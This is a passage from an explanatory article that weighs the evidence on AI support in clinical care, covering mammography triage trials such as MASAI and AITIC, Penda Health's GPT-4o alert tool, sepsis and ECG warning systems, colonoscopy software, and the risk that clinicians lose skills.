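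With enough data, the outputs become proportional to each option's chance of being right. For the pacemaker X-ray, suppose the AI gives "yes" a 70% chance and "no" 30%, and the clinician is right 88% of the time. These add up to 188, and dividing each by that total gives outputs of 37% for "yes", 16% for "no" and 47% for "defer", so the system defers. It would also narrowly defer on the clear X-ray, where the clinician's chance of being right is 97% and the AI's is 96%, because this basic version has no penalty for asking the clinician. Developers can add this penalty by pushing up "defer" a little less during training.

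This method requires training the diagnostic model itself, which a hospital that buys finished software usually can't do. CoDoC, which researchers at Google built, works with an existing product. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023):

1. The existing AI gives each past case a score between 0 and 1.
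2. The hospital adds the clinician's decision and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC doesn't need the images.
3. CoDoC estimates, for each range of scores, whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right.
4. It marks the ranges in which the clinician does better.
5. A new patient whose score falls in a marked range goes to the clinician. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

On past data from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while missing the same share of cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These 2023 results assume that clinicians would have made the same decisions on the deferred cases if they had seen only those cases. CoDoC also can't distinguish two patients with the same score, even if one has a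 pacemaker and clinicians would do much better on that image.

An AI that performs worse than the human overall can still be useful in such a system. In another test, on past mammograms from Germany, software from the company Vara detected 84.6% of cancers on its own, while the average radiologist detected about 87%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. The software referred a mammogram to a radiologist when its confidence was too low to rule out cancer, and the combination did better than either alone, according to Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads*.

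### How MASAI sorted the mammograms

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious kind of sorting on real patients, in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7.0 gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If the software failed to produce a score, the mammogram got the standard double reading.

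The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid these marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The radiologists had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis, shows how well the score separated the women. It covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The table omits the 306 who had no score.

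| AI score | Women | Readers | Recalled | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 259 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 416 | 208 | 14 |

The second reader therefore reviewed the group of mammograms that contained most of the cancers. The next table gives the results for the whole trial, with the last three rows taken from the 2026 follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

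| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

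Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44.2% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the scores and marks, because the AI group had all of them. Since most women in that group had one fewer reader, the scores and marks probably account for much of the gain in detection.

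The trial used one make of mammography machine and took place in Sweden, where recall rates are low by international standards. All 16 radiologists worked in one unit in Malmö, and most were experienced. A programme with less experienced readers might not do as well with one reader per scan.

### Why interval cancers matter more than detection counts

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. A programme can raise its detection count by finding harmless cancers, but that does little to reduce interval cancers, because a cancer that would never have caused symptoms would hardly ever have become one. Lång and colleagues give the example of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, which finds more cancers but has not convincingly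 reduced interval cancers.

MASAI tested whether AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial narrowly met its goal, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* overstates the result when it describes the trial as the first to show that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer.

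The rise in sensitivity sounds more decisive, but it depends heavily on the detection count. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so:

- with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers and the 76 extra cancers had all been harmless, sensitivity would have risen to 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%. Most of the gain in sensitivity could therefore have occurred without any benefit to the women.

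### Overdiagnosis

The AI group had about 420 cancers in total and the other group about 355. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with roughly the same number. Some of the difference of 65 may be chance. The rest must be cancers that AI-supported screening found before they would have caused symptoms, or cancers that would never have caused any. Finding this second kind is overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to surgery and other treatment they don't need.

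A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because harmless cancers would usually have these features too. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly.

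Other details are more reassuring. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers (cancers still confined to the milk ducts), the kind most likely to be harmless, but the AI group had 12 more high-grade ones. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 mm (38 against 48). This would be expected if screening had caught some of them earlier, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

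The next screening round should help settle whether AI mostly found cancers early or mostly found harmless ones. If it found them early, fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group next time, but if most were harmless, later rounds should show little or no drop. The MASAI team is already working on the next round, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

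### PRAIM and the problem of choice

*Nationwide real world implementation of AI* (2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women, 260,739 of them with AI support. Two radiologists read each mammogram in both groups. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it.

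The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed from the start. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 women have suspicious-looking mammograms, and 20 per 1,000 of them have cancer. The other 80,000 have plain mammograms, and 2 per 1,000 of them have cancer. Suppose also that the AI has no effect, but radiologists turn it on for 60% of the suspicious mammograms and 50% of the plain ones.

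| | Suspicious | Plain | Cancers found | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 12,000 | 40,000 | 240 + 80 = 320 | 6.2 |
| Without AI | 8,000 | 40,000 | 160 + 80 = 240 | 5.0 |

A useless tool appears to find 23% more cancers. A useful tool could look harmful if radiologists preferred to use it on plain mammograms. The radiologists who like the software may also be better or worse at reading mammograms than their colleagues.

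The PRAIM researchers adjusted statistically for which radiologists read each mammogram and for the AI's own assessment of it. This corrects the imbalance in the example if the AI's assessment captures what made a mammogram look suspicious, but it can't correct for anything the study didn't record. PRAIM is good evidence that AI-supported reading can work at many sites without obvious problems, but MASAI is better evidence that AI was the reason more cancers were found.

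MASAI took place in a single region, so another health system should repeat it. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England has begun a £10 million programme to test AI in breast screening on nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

For some years, researchers have considered removing humans from part of the process. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study by Dembrower and colleagues, who used old Swedish mammograms to simulate a "no radiologist" stream for low-risk women. They found that software could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists had detected.

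AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, whose results were published in March 2026, tested this approach in a running screening programme. Transpara cleared the mammograms it scored as low risk, about two-thirds of the total, and radiologists assessed the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that, compared with standard reading, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about six more false alarms for each extra cancer detected. The extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read, because those the AI cleared couldn't lead to a recall.

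No woman in AITIC depended on the AI alone, because radiologists also double-read every mammogram in parallel, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. This protected the women and allowed a direct comparison of the two approaches on the same images. But if the AI cleared a cancer and the radiologists caught it, the woman got treatment, so the trial can't show what would have happened to her without the radiologists' reading.

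If MASAI's screening programme had let the AI clear all 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, it would have missed six of the 244 cancers found at screening and avoided 253 false alarms. For each cancer missed, it would have avoided about 5,077 readings and 42 false alarms. At 50 readings an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, those readings would take a radiologist about 100 hours. Some of the 259 recalls in this group were for symptoms such as a lump, which the programme would still have had to follow up.

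This decision applies the deferral rule to actual harms instead of percentages, and reasonable people could disagree about it. Radiologists might well prevent more harm by spending a hundred hours on women with symptoms. A stricter cut-off wouldn't obviously make the decision easier, because the six cancers were spread across the low scores, with three among the 16,996 women who scored 1 to 3.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, concluded that nobody had yet produced the evidence needed to replace the radiologist. AITIC adds evidence, but a trial that actually left the low-risk mammograms unread would be a much stronger test.

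### Cancers that both miss

Sorting mammograms by risk score works badly for cancers that the AI has difficulty detecting, because those mammograms get one reader or none. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, only 45.0% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer got the top score from Transpara 1.7, the version MASAI used. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found (93.5%, up from 87.1%) but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5%). An upgrade can therefore bring the software's scores closer to radiologists' findings without helping to detect the cancers they miss.

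For many of these cancers, a second reader wouldn't help either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 68.9% of cases, they saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Better reading might have caught the other 31.1%.

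Invasive lobular cancer, a less common type that is often subtle on a mammogram, is a particular worry. It was the main type that radiologists in MASAI found less often with AI (31 cases with AI, 40 without). The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that found no tendency for AI to give lobular cancers low scores. But a small Spanish study found the same pattern, so programmes that use AI should count these cancers separately.

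Checking a sample of the cleared mammograms won't reveal much. If a programme clears 30,000 mammograms, a radiologist who reads a random 5% will read 1,500. If about one in 5,000 cleared mammograms shows a detectable cancer, the radiologist has only about a one in four chance of finding any. Linking screening records to a cancer registry would identify far more of the missed cancers, but the results take two years or more.

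### Less attention to low-risk cases

A radiologist who sees a score of 2 knows that cancer is very unlikely and may look less carefully. Lång and colleagues intended some of this influence in MASAI. They expected the score to help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But it can also lead a radiologist to miss a cancer that the software scored too low, as in the experiments with wrong labels, and in MASAI there would have been no second reader to catch it.

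The overall results suggest that this didn't do serious damage during the trial, but it could get worse with time. Lång and colleagues themselves warn that evidence of safety may lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much. The radiologists in MASAI were using a new tool in a study. After five years of low scores that are nearly always right, a single reader may only glance at those mammograms.

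The MASAI team could measure part of this effect with mammograms it already has. It could run Transpara on the stored images from the standard group, whose radiologists never saw a score, and count how many cancers they found among women who would have scored 1 to 7. If two readers without scores found many more cancers than one reader with scores did, the low-risk label or the loss of the second reader is causing radiologists to miss cancers. To separate those two causes, a programme could hide the score on a random half of its low-risk mammograms and compare how many cancers a single reader finds in each half. Because so few women in this group have cancer, the comparison would need hundreds of thousands of women, or a set of known cancers mixed in among the ordinary mammograms.

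## Do patients fare better when their clinicians use AI?

The MASAI researchers followed women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Most studies of AI advice end much sooner and use only process measures, which record what the clinician did, such as the diagnosis they wrote down or how soon they gave a drug. Few trials of LLMs have used outcome measures, which record what happened to the patient. The most informative of these so far took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi.

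### How AI Consult checks a visit

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, treat most of Penda's patients, often without a senior colleague to ask. Penda's first LLM tool, in 2024, gave advice only when they clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. AI Consult, the version that replaced it in January 2025, runs by itself:

1. The clinical officer fills in one part of the record (main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on to another.
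2. The software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of what deserves each colour.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinical officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that they must acknowledge before continuing.
5. If they change the record, the software checks it again. They can also leave it as it is.

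Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinical officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how the tool helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, find a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. He had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Njeri says the advice is helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

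### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis.

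Those 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly sampled visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. The results below cover March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the study's other figures.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
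|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 57% | 49% |

The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI. But they were judging the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note had about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would look careless, so part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better record-keeping.

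When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. Such disagreement usually obscures a real difference between groups rather than creating a false one, but it makes the error rates themselves doubtful.

The extra checking also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it, and the added time is a burden for clinicians who may see five or six patients an hour.

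### The ignored alerts and the two deaths

In the comparison group, the software ran silently and stored the alerts it would have shown, so Penda could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference.

Some clinicians probably didn't see the alerts in time because the software had become slow and some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda cut the average wait to under three seconds, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and told each of them how their unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

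The reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, compared with 12.7% afterwards. The coaching may well explain the larger reduction, but the first figure is uncertain (−3.0% to 11.1%), and clinicians might have improved with practice anyway. Scoring clinicians on their red alerts also gives them a reason to write whatever turns the alert green. Another clinic chain that installed the software without the coaching shouldn't expect the same results.

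Two of the 12 patient safety reports that Penda's staff filed during the study were about deaths, one in each group. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the software had produced several red alerts, which were hidden from the clinician, recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after several red alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This death happened early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

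Korom and colleagues think both deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. The alerts seem to have been about the right problems. But almost half of all visits triggered a red alert at some point, so a red alert before a death is weak evidence that the software can pick out patients in danger. None of the 12 reports involved advice that created a new risk. In three cases the AI failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy got a drug she shouldn't have taken.

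Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among patients whose clinicians had AI, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda got answers for only about 38% of visits.

Patients' behaviour is a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted. A clinic that stopped prescribing unnecessary antibiotics might therefore look worse on this measure.

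### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The model was again GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study.

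The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure meant a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know the patient's group reviewed each event.

In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the event was less common with AI, after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers.

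| | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Better rating for diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
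| Incorrect use of malaria drugs | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |

The ratings come from six Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits. They clearly preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans written with AI, yet the trial detected no improvement in prescribing for fever or malaria, or in the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. The AI may have improved the notes more than the care, or the groups of patients with these conditions may have been too small to show an improvement. The interval for antibiotics includes both a sizeable improvement and a sizeable decline.

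Antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient with AI, while running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert and rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses were among the 805 cases in which they followed it partly or not at all. Clinicians therefore seem to have left a lot of good advice unused.

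The timing of the trial may also have reduced the difference between the groups. Penda's earlier rollout ended on 18 April, and enrolment in the trial began on 22 April. Unless Penda kept everyone in the same group for both, some clinicians in the comparison group had just spent weeks with AI Consult and may have kept some habits they learned from it.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

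Treatment failed slightly more often with AI, for a raw odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests about 23% fewer failures. WEMU reports this decrease but doesn't mention that the raw count was higher with AI.

Both figures can be correct because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the others. In an invented example of how this imbalance can affect results, AI prevents a quarter of treatment failures at each of two clinics.

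| | Clinic with sicker patients | Clinic with healthier patients | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 18 of 2,000 (0.9%) | 78 of 4,000 (1.95%) |
| Without AI | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.90%) |

The AI group does worse overall because half of its patients attended the clinic that treats sicker people, compared with a quarter of the other group. The trial's statistical model roughly removes this problem by comparing patients within each clinic. It also adjusts for differences between clinical officers, so a few officers with many failures could have skewed the overall comparison in a similar way.

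The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but its interval is still consistent with no effect. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is less convincing than it sounds because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Randomising within each clinic, as Penda did in the 2025 study, would have made the groups more alike, but not identical, because Penda's clinicians work at several clinics.

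### How many patients a trial needs

Treatment failure was rare, and rare outcomes require enormous trials. If p₁ is the failure rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, then

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula does not account for clustering, so a trial that randomises clinicians needs more patients than the formula gives.

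| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 |

The Penda researchers planned for the first row, in which AI halves treatment failures. They aimed to enrol 9,000 patients, allowing for clustering and dropouts. Expecting so large an effect was optimistic, since the 2025 study had found only 13% fewer treatment errors. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That is close to the 146,000 (two groups of 73,000) needed to detect a fall in the failure rate to 1.8%.

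Most errors in primary care also do no lasting harm. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many patients have conditions that get better on their own. Suppose AI prevents treatment errors in 7 visits out of 100, as in the 2025 study, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure. A failure rate of 2.0% would then fall to 1.86%, and a trial would need about 150,000 patients per group to detect the difference. This improvement would still help thousands of people in a country with millions of primary care visits a year.

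Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so finding enough patients is possible, but phoning them all and reviewing every event would be much harder. A cheaper trial could count hospital admissions and deaths from existing records, but these are rarer still. Detecting a fall in their rate from 0.4% to 0.3% would take about 55,000 patients per group. The alternative is to test AI on patients who are much more likely to die or deteriorate.

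### Fast and slow responses to sepsis alerts

Sepsis kills enough hospital patients for a study to detect a difference in deaths. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022). *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review from August 2026, reports the main result for 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody confirmed it within that time, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

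That would be a very large benefit, but the study didn't compare patients with and without TREWS. The software flagged every patient in the comparison, and hospital staff determined who got a fast response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients whose alerts waited longer may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could affect survival with or without an alert.

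Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive on quiet shifts, where 12% die, and 1,000 on busy shifts, where 20% die. Suppose also that staff confirm 80% of alerts within three hours on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones, and that fast confirmation has no effect on survival.

| | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast confirmation | 800 patients, 96 deaths | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 176 of 1,200 (14.7%) |
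| Slow or no confirmation | 200 patients, 24 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths | 144 of 800 (18.0%) |

In this example, a useless alert appears to lower mortality by 3.3 percentage points, the same reduction as in the TREWS study. The TREWS researchers adjusted for many differences between patients but, as in PRAIM, couldn't adjust for differences that weren't recorded. They describe the result as an association.

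The opposite bias is also possible. If staff respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, fast responses will seem less useful than they are.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 article, calls the TREWS study a trial and says it showed reduced mortality, which overstates the evidence. It also credits the system's success partly to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing two versions of the software.

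There is less randomised evidence on sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies had looked at effects on real care. One was a cluster-randomised trial at a hospital in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. Time to antibiotics is a process measure, but it is clearly linked to survival in the sickest patients. Researchers could measure the effect on deaths by randomly choosing which wards see the alerts and running the software silently on the others.

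### Electrocardiograms

The strongest evidence that AI advice can save lives comes from a randomised trial in Taiwan, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. Their software used electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 15,965 hospital patients to estimate each patient's risk of dying. In the AI group, physicians received a report and a warning message about high-risk patients.

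Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others had died. The relative reduction was 17% (confidence interval 1% to 30%), so the true benefit could be very small. The reduction came mainly from patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, among whom it was 31%. These patients also received more intensive care in the AI group. Both findings are what one would expect if the warnings worked, but this is one trial in one health system, and it should be repeated in another.

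Other electrocardiogram trials measured earlier steps in care, such as diagnosis and time to treatment. EAGLE, which Yao and colleagues published in 2021, tested AI software for detecting a weak heart pump in 22,641 US primary care patients. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients when they had the AI and 1.6% when they didn't, but the trial didn't establish that those patients lived longer. ARISE, another Taiwanese trial, used AI to spot heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. The median time from arrival to reopening the artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. Earlier treatment of such heart attacks saves lives, so this measure is more convincing evidence of benefit to patients than most process measures.

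### Polyps and cancers

Researchers have run far more randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, but they have mainly counted adenomas rather than cancers. In 2023, Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 trials with 18,232 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.0% of patients with AI and 35.9% without it. Doctors using AI did not clearly find a greater number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, and they removed more harmless polyps.

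The case for a benefit relies on a second kind of study, which links doctors' detection rates to their patients' later risk of cancer. In a 2014 study of more than 300,000 colonoscopies, Corley and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer before the next examination. If the same relationship held for increases due to AI, eight extra points would lower the risk by about 22% (1 − 0.97⁸).

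In colonoscopy, the link between higher detection rates and fewer cancers may not hold when software raises the rate. A doctor with a high detection rate is probably more careful in general, and finds large, flat and hidden growths as well as small ones. Software that mostly helps doctors find more small adenomas can raise the rate by the same amount while preventing fewer cancers. It also can't mark a growth that the camera never passes.

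An adenoma usually takes years to become cancer, and the pooled trials were too short to measure cancer rates. In 2025, an international panel in the *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use of the software. The panel relied on a simulation, which predicted that the software would prevent about one cancer per 1,000 people over ten years but lead to many more follow-up colonoscopies. Reasonable patients could disagree about whether that benefit is worth the extra procedures.

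### From correct advice to better health

Correct advice helps a patient only if several things happen afterwards, and each step has failed somewhere.

| Step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The AI identifies the problem | Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis in Michigan |
| The clinician sees the advice in time | Some Penda clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines |
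| The advice adds something new | In the MARS-ED trial, the risk score matched the physician's expectation in almost half of cases |
| The clinician acts on it | Penda's clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the red alerts that physicians reviewed |
| The action changes the patient's health | Colonoscopy software finds more adenomas, but without a clear gain in the most dangerous ones |
| The study is large enough to detect the change | The 2026 Penda trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures |

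The losses compound, so if each of the first five steps succeeds 70% of the time, only 17% of the problems that AI could have solved lead to a better result for the patient.

It is usually best to improve the weakest step first, which at Penda was getting clinicians to follow the AI's advice. Physicians rated about 92% of red-alert outputs safe and appropriate, so perfect advice would produce only 9% more good alerts. Doubling the share of alerts that clinicians follow fully could roughly double the benefit from those alerts, provided clinicians don't also start following the 4% that are unsafe. Getting clinicians to act on the advice they already receive would therefore help these clinics more than a newer model would, unless that model also found many problems that GPT-4o missed.

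The Taiwanese trial took place under more favourable conditions. Its patients were already in hospital, many of those with high-risk electrocardiograms were in real danger, the warning went straight to a physician, and the hospital could offer intensive care. No randomised trial of similar size has tested LLM support in patients that sick. The SHAKED trial in an emergency department was much smaller and found little measurable difference. A trial that randomised whole general hospital wards and counted deaths and transfers to intensive care would need far fewer patients than one in primary care, and could use records that hospitals already keep.

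## Do clinicians lose skills by working with AI?

A clinician who has worked with AI for years may lose skill and do worse when the software is down. Lost skill also matters while the software is running, because the clinician is supposed to catch its mistakes. In the earlier example, the clinician was right in 75% of cases, the AI in 87% and the pair in 85.4%. If the clinician's accuracy without the AI drops six points to 69% and nothing else changes, the pair's accuracy drops 2.4 points to 83.0%. The real drop would probably be larger, since a less skilled clinician is likely to be worse at spotting the AI's wrong answers.

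*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, an article from October 2026, distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling and mis-skilling. Deskilling happens to experienced doctors whose unaided reasoning declines after long reliance on AI. Never-skilling happens to trainees who see the AI's answers before they have learned to work out their own. Mis-skilling means learning the AI's mistakes and repeating them.

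Each problem needs a different test. Researchers test for deskilling by measuring how the same doctors perform without AI before and after a period of using it. To test for never-skilling, they compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it. To test for mis-skilling, they check whether doctors working alone make the errors typical of the software they used. The most direct clinical evidence is on deskilling in colonoscopy.

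### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that automation erodes people's skills is much older than medical AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about people who supervise automated industrial processes. In a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), she argued that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave the operator every task that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator then spends most of the time monitoring and has to take over when something goes wrong.

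Skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge wrote that after a long period of only monitoring, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her as saying that automation can therefore make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

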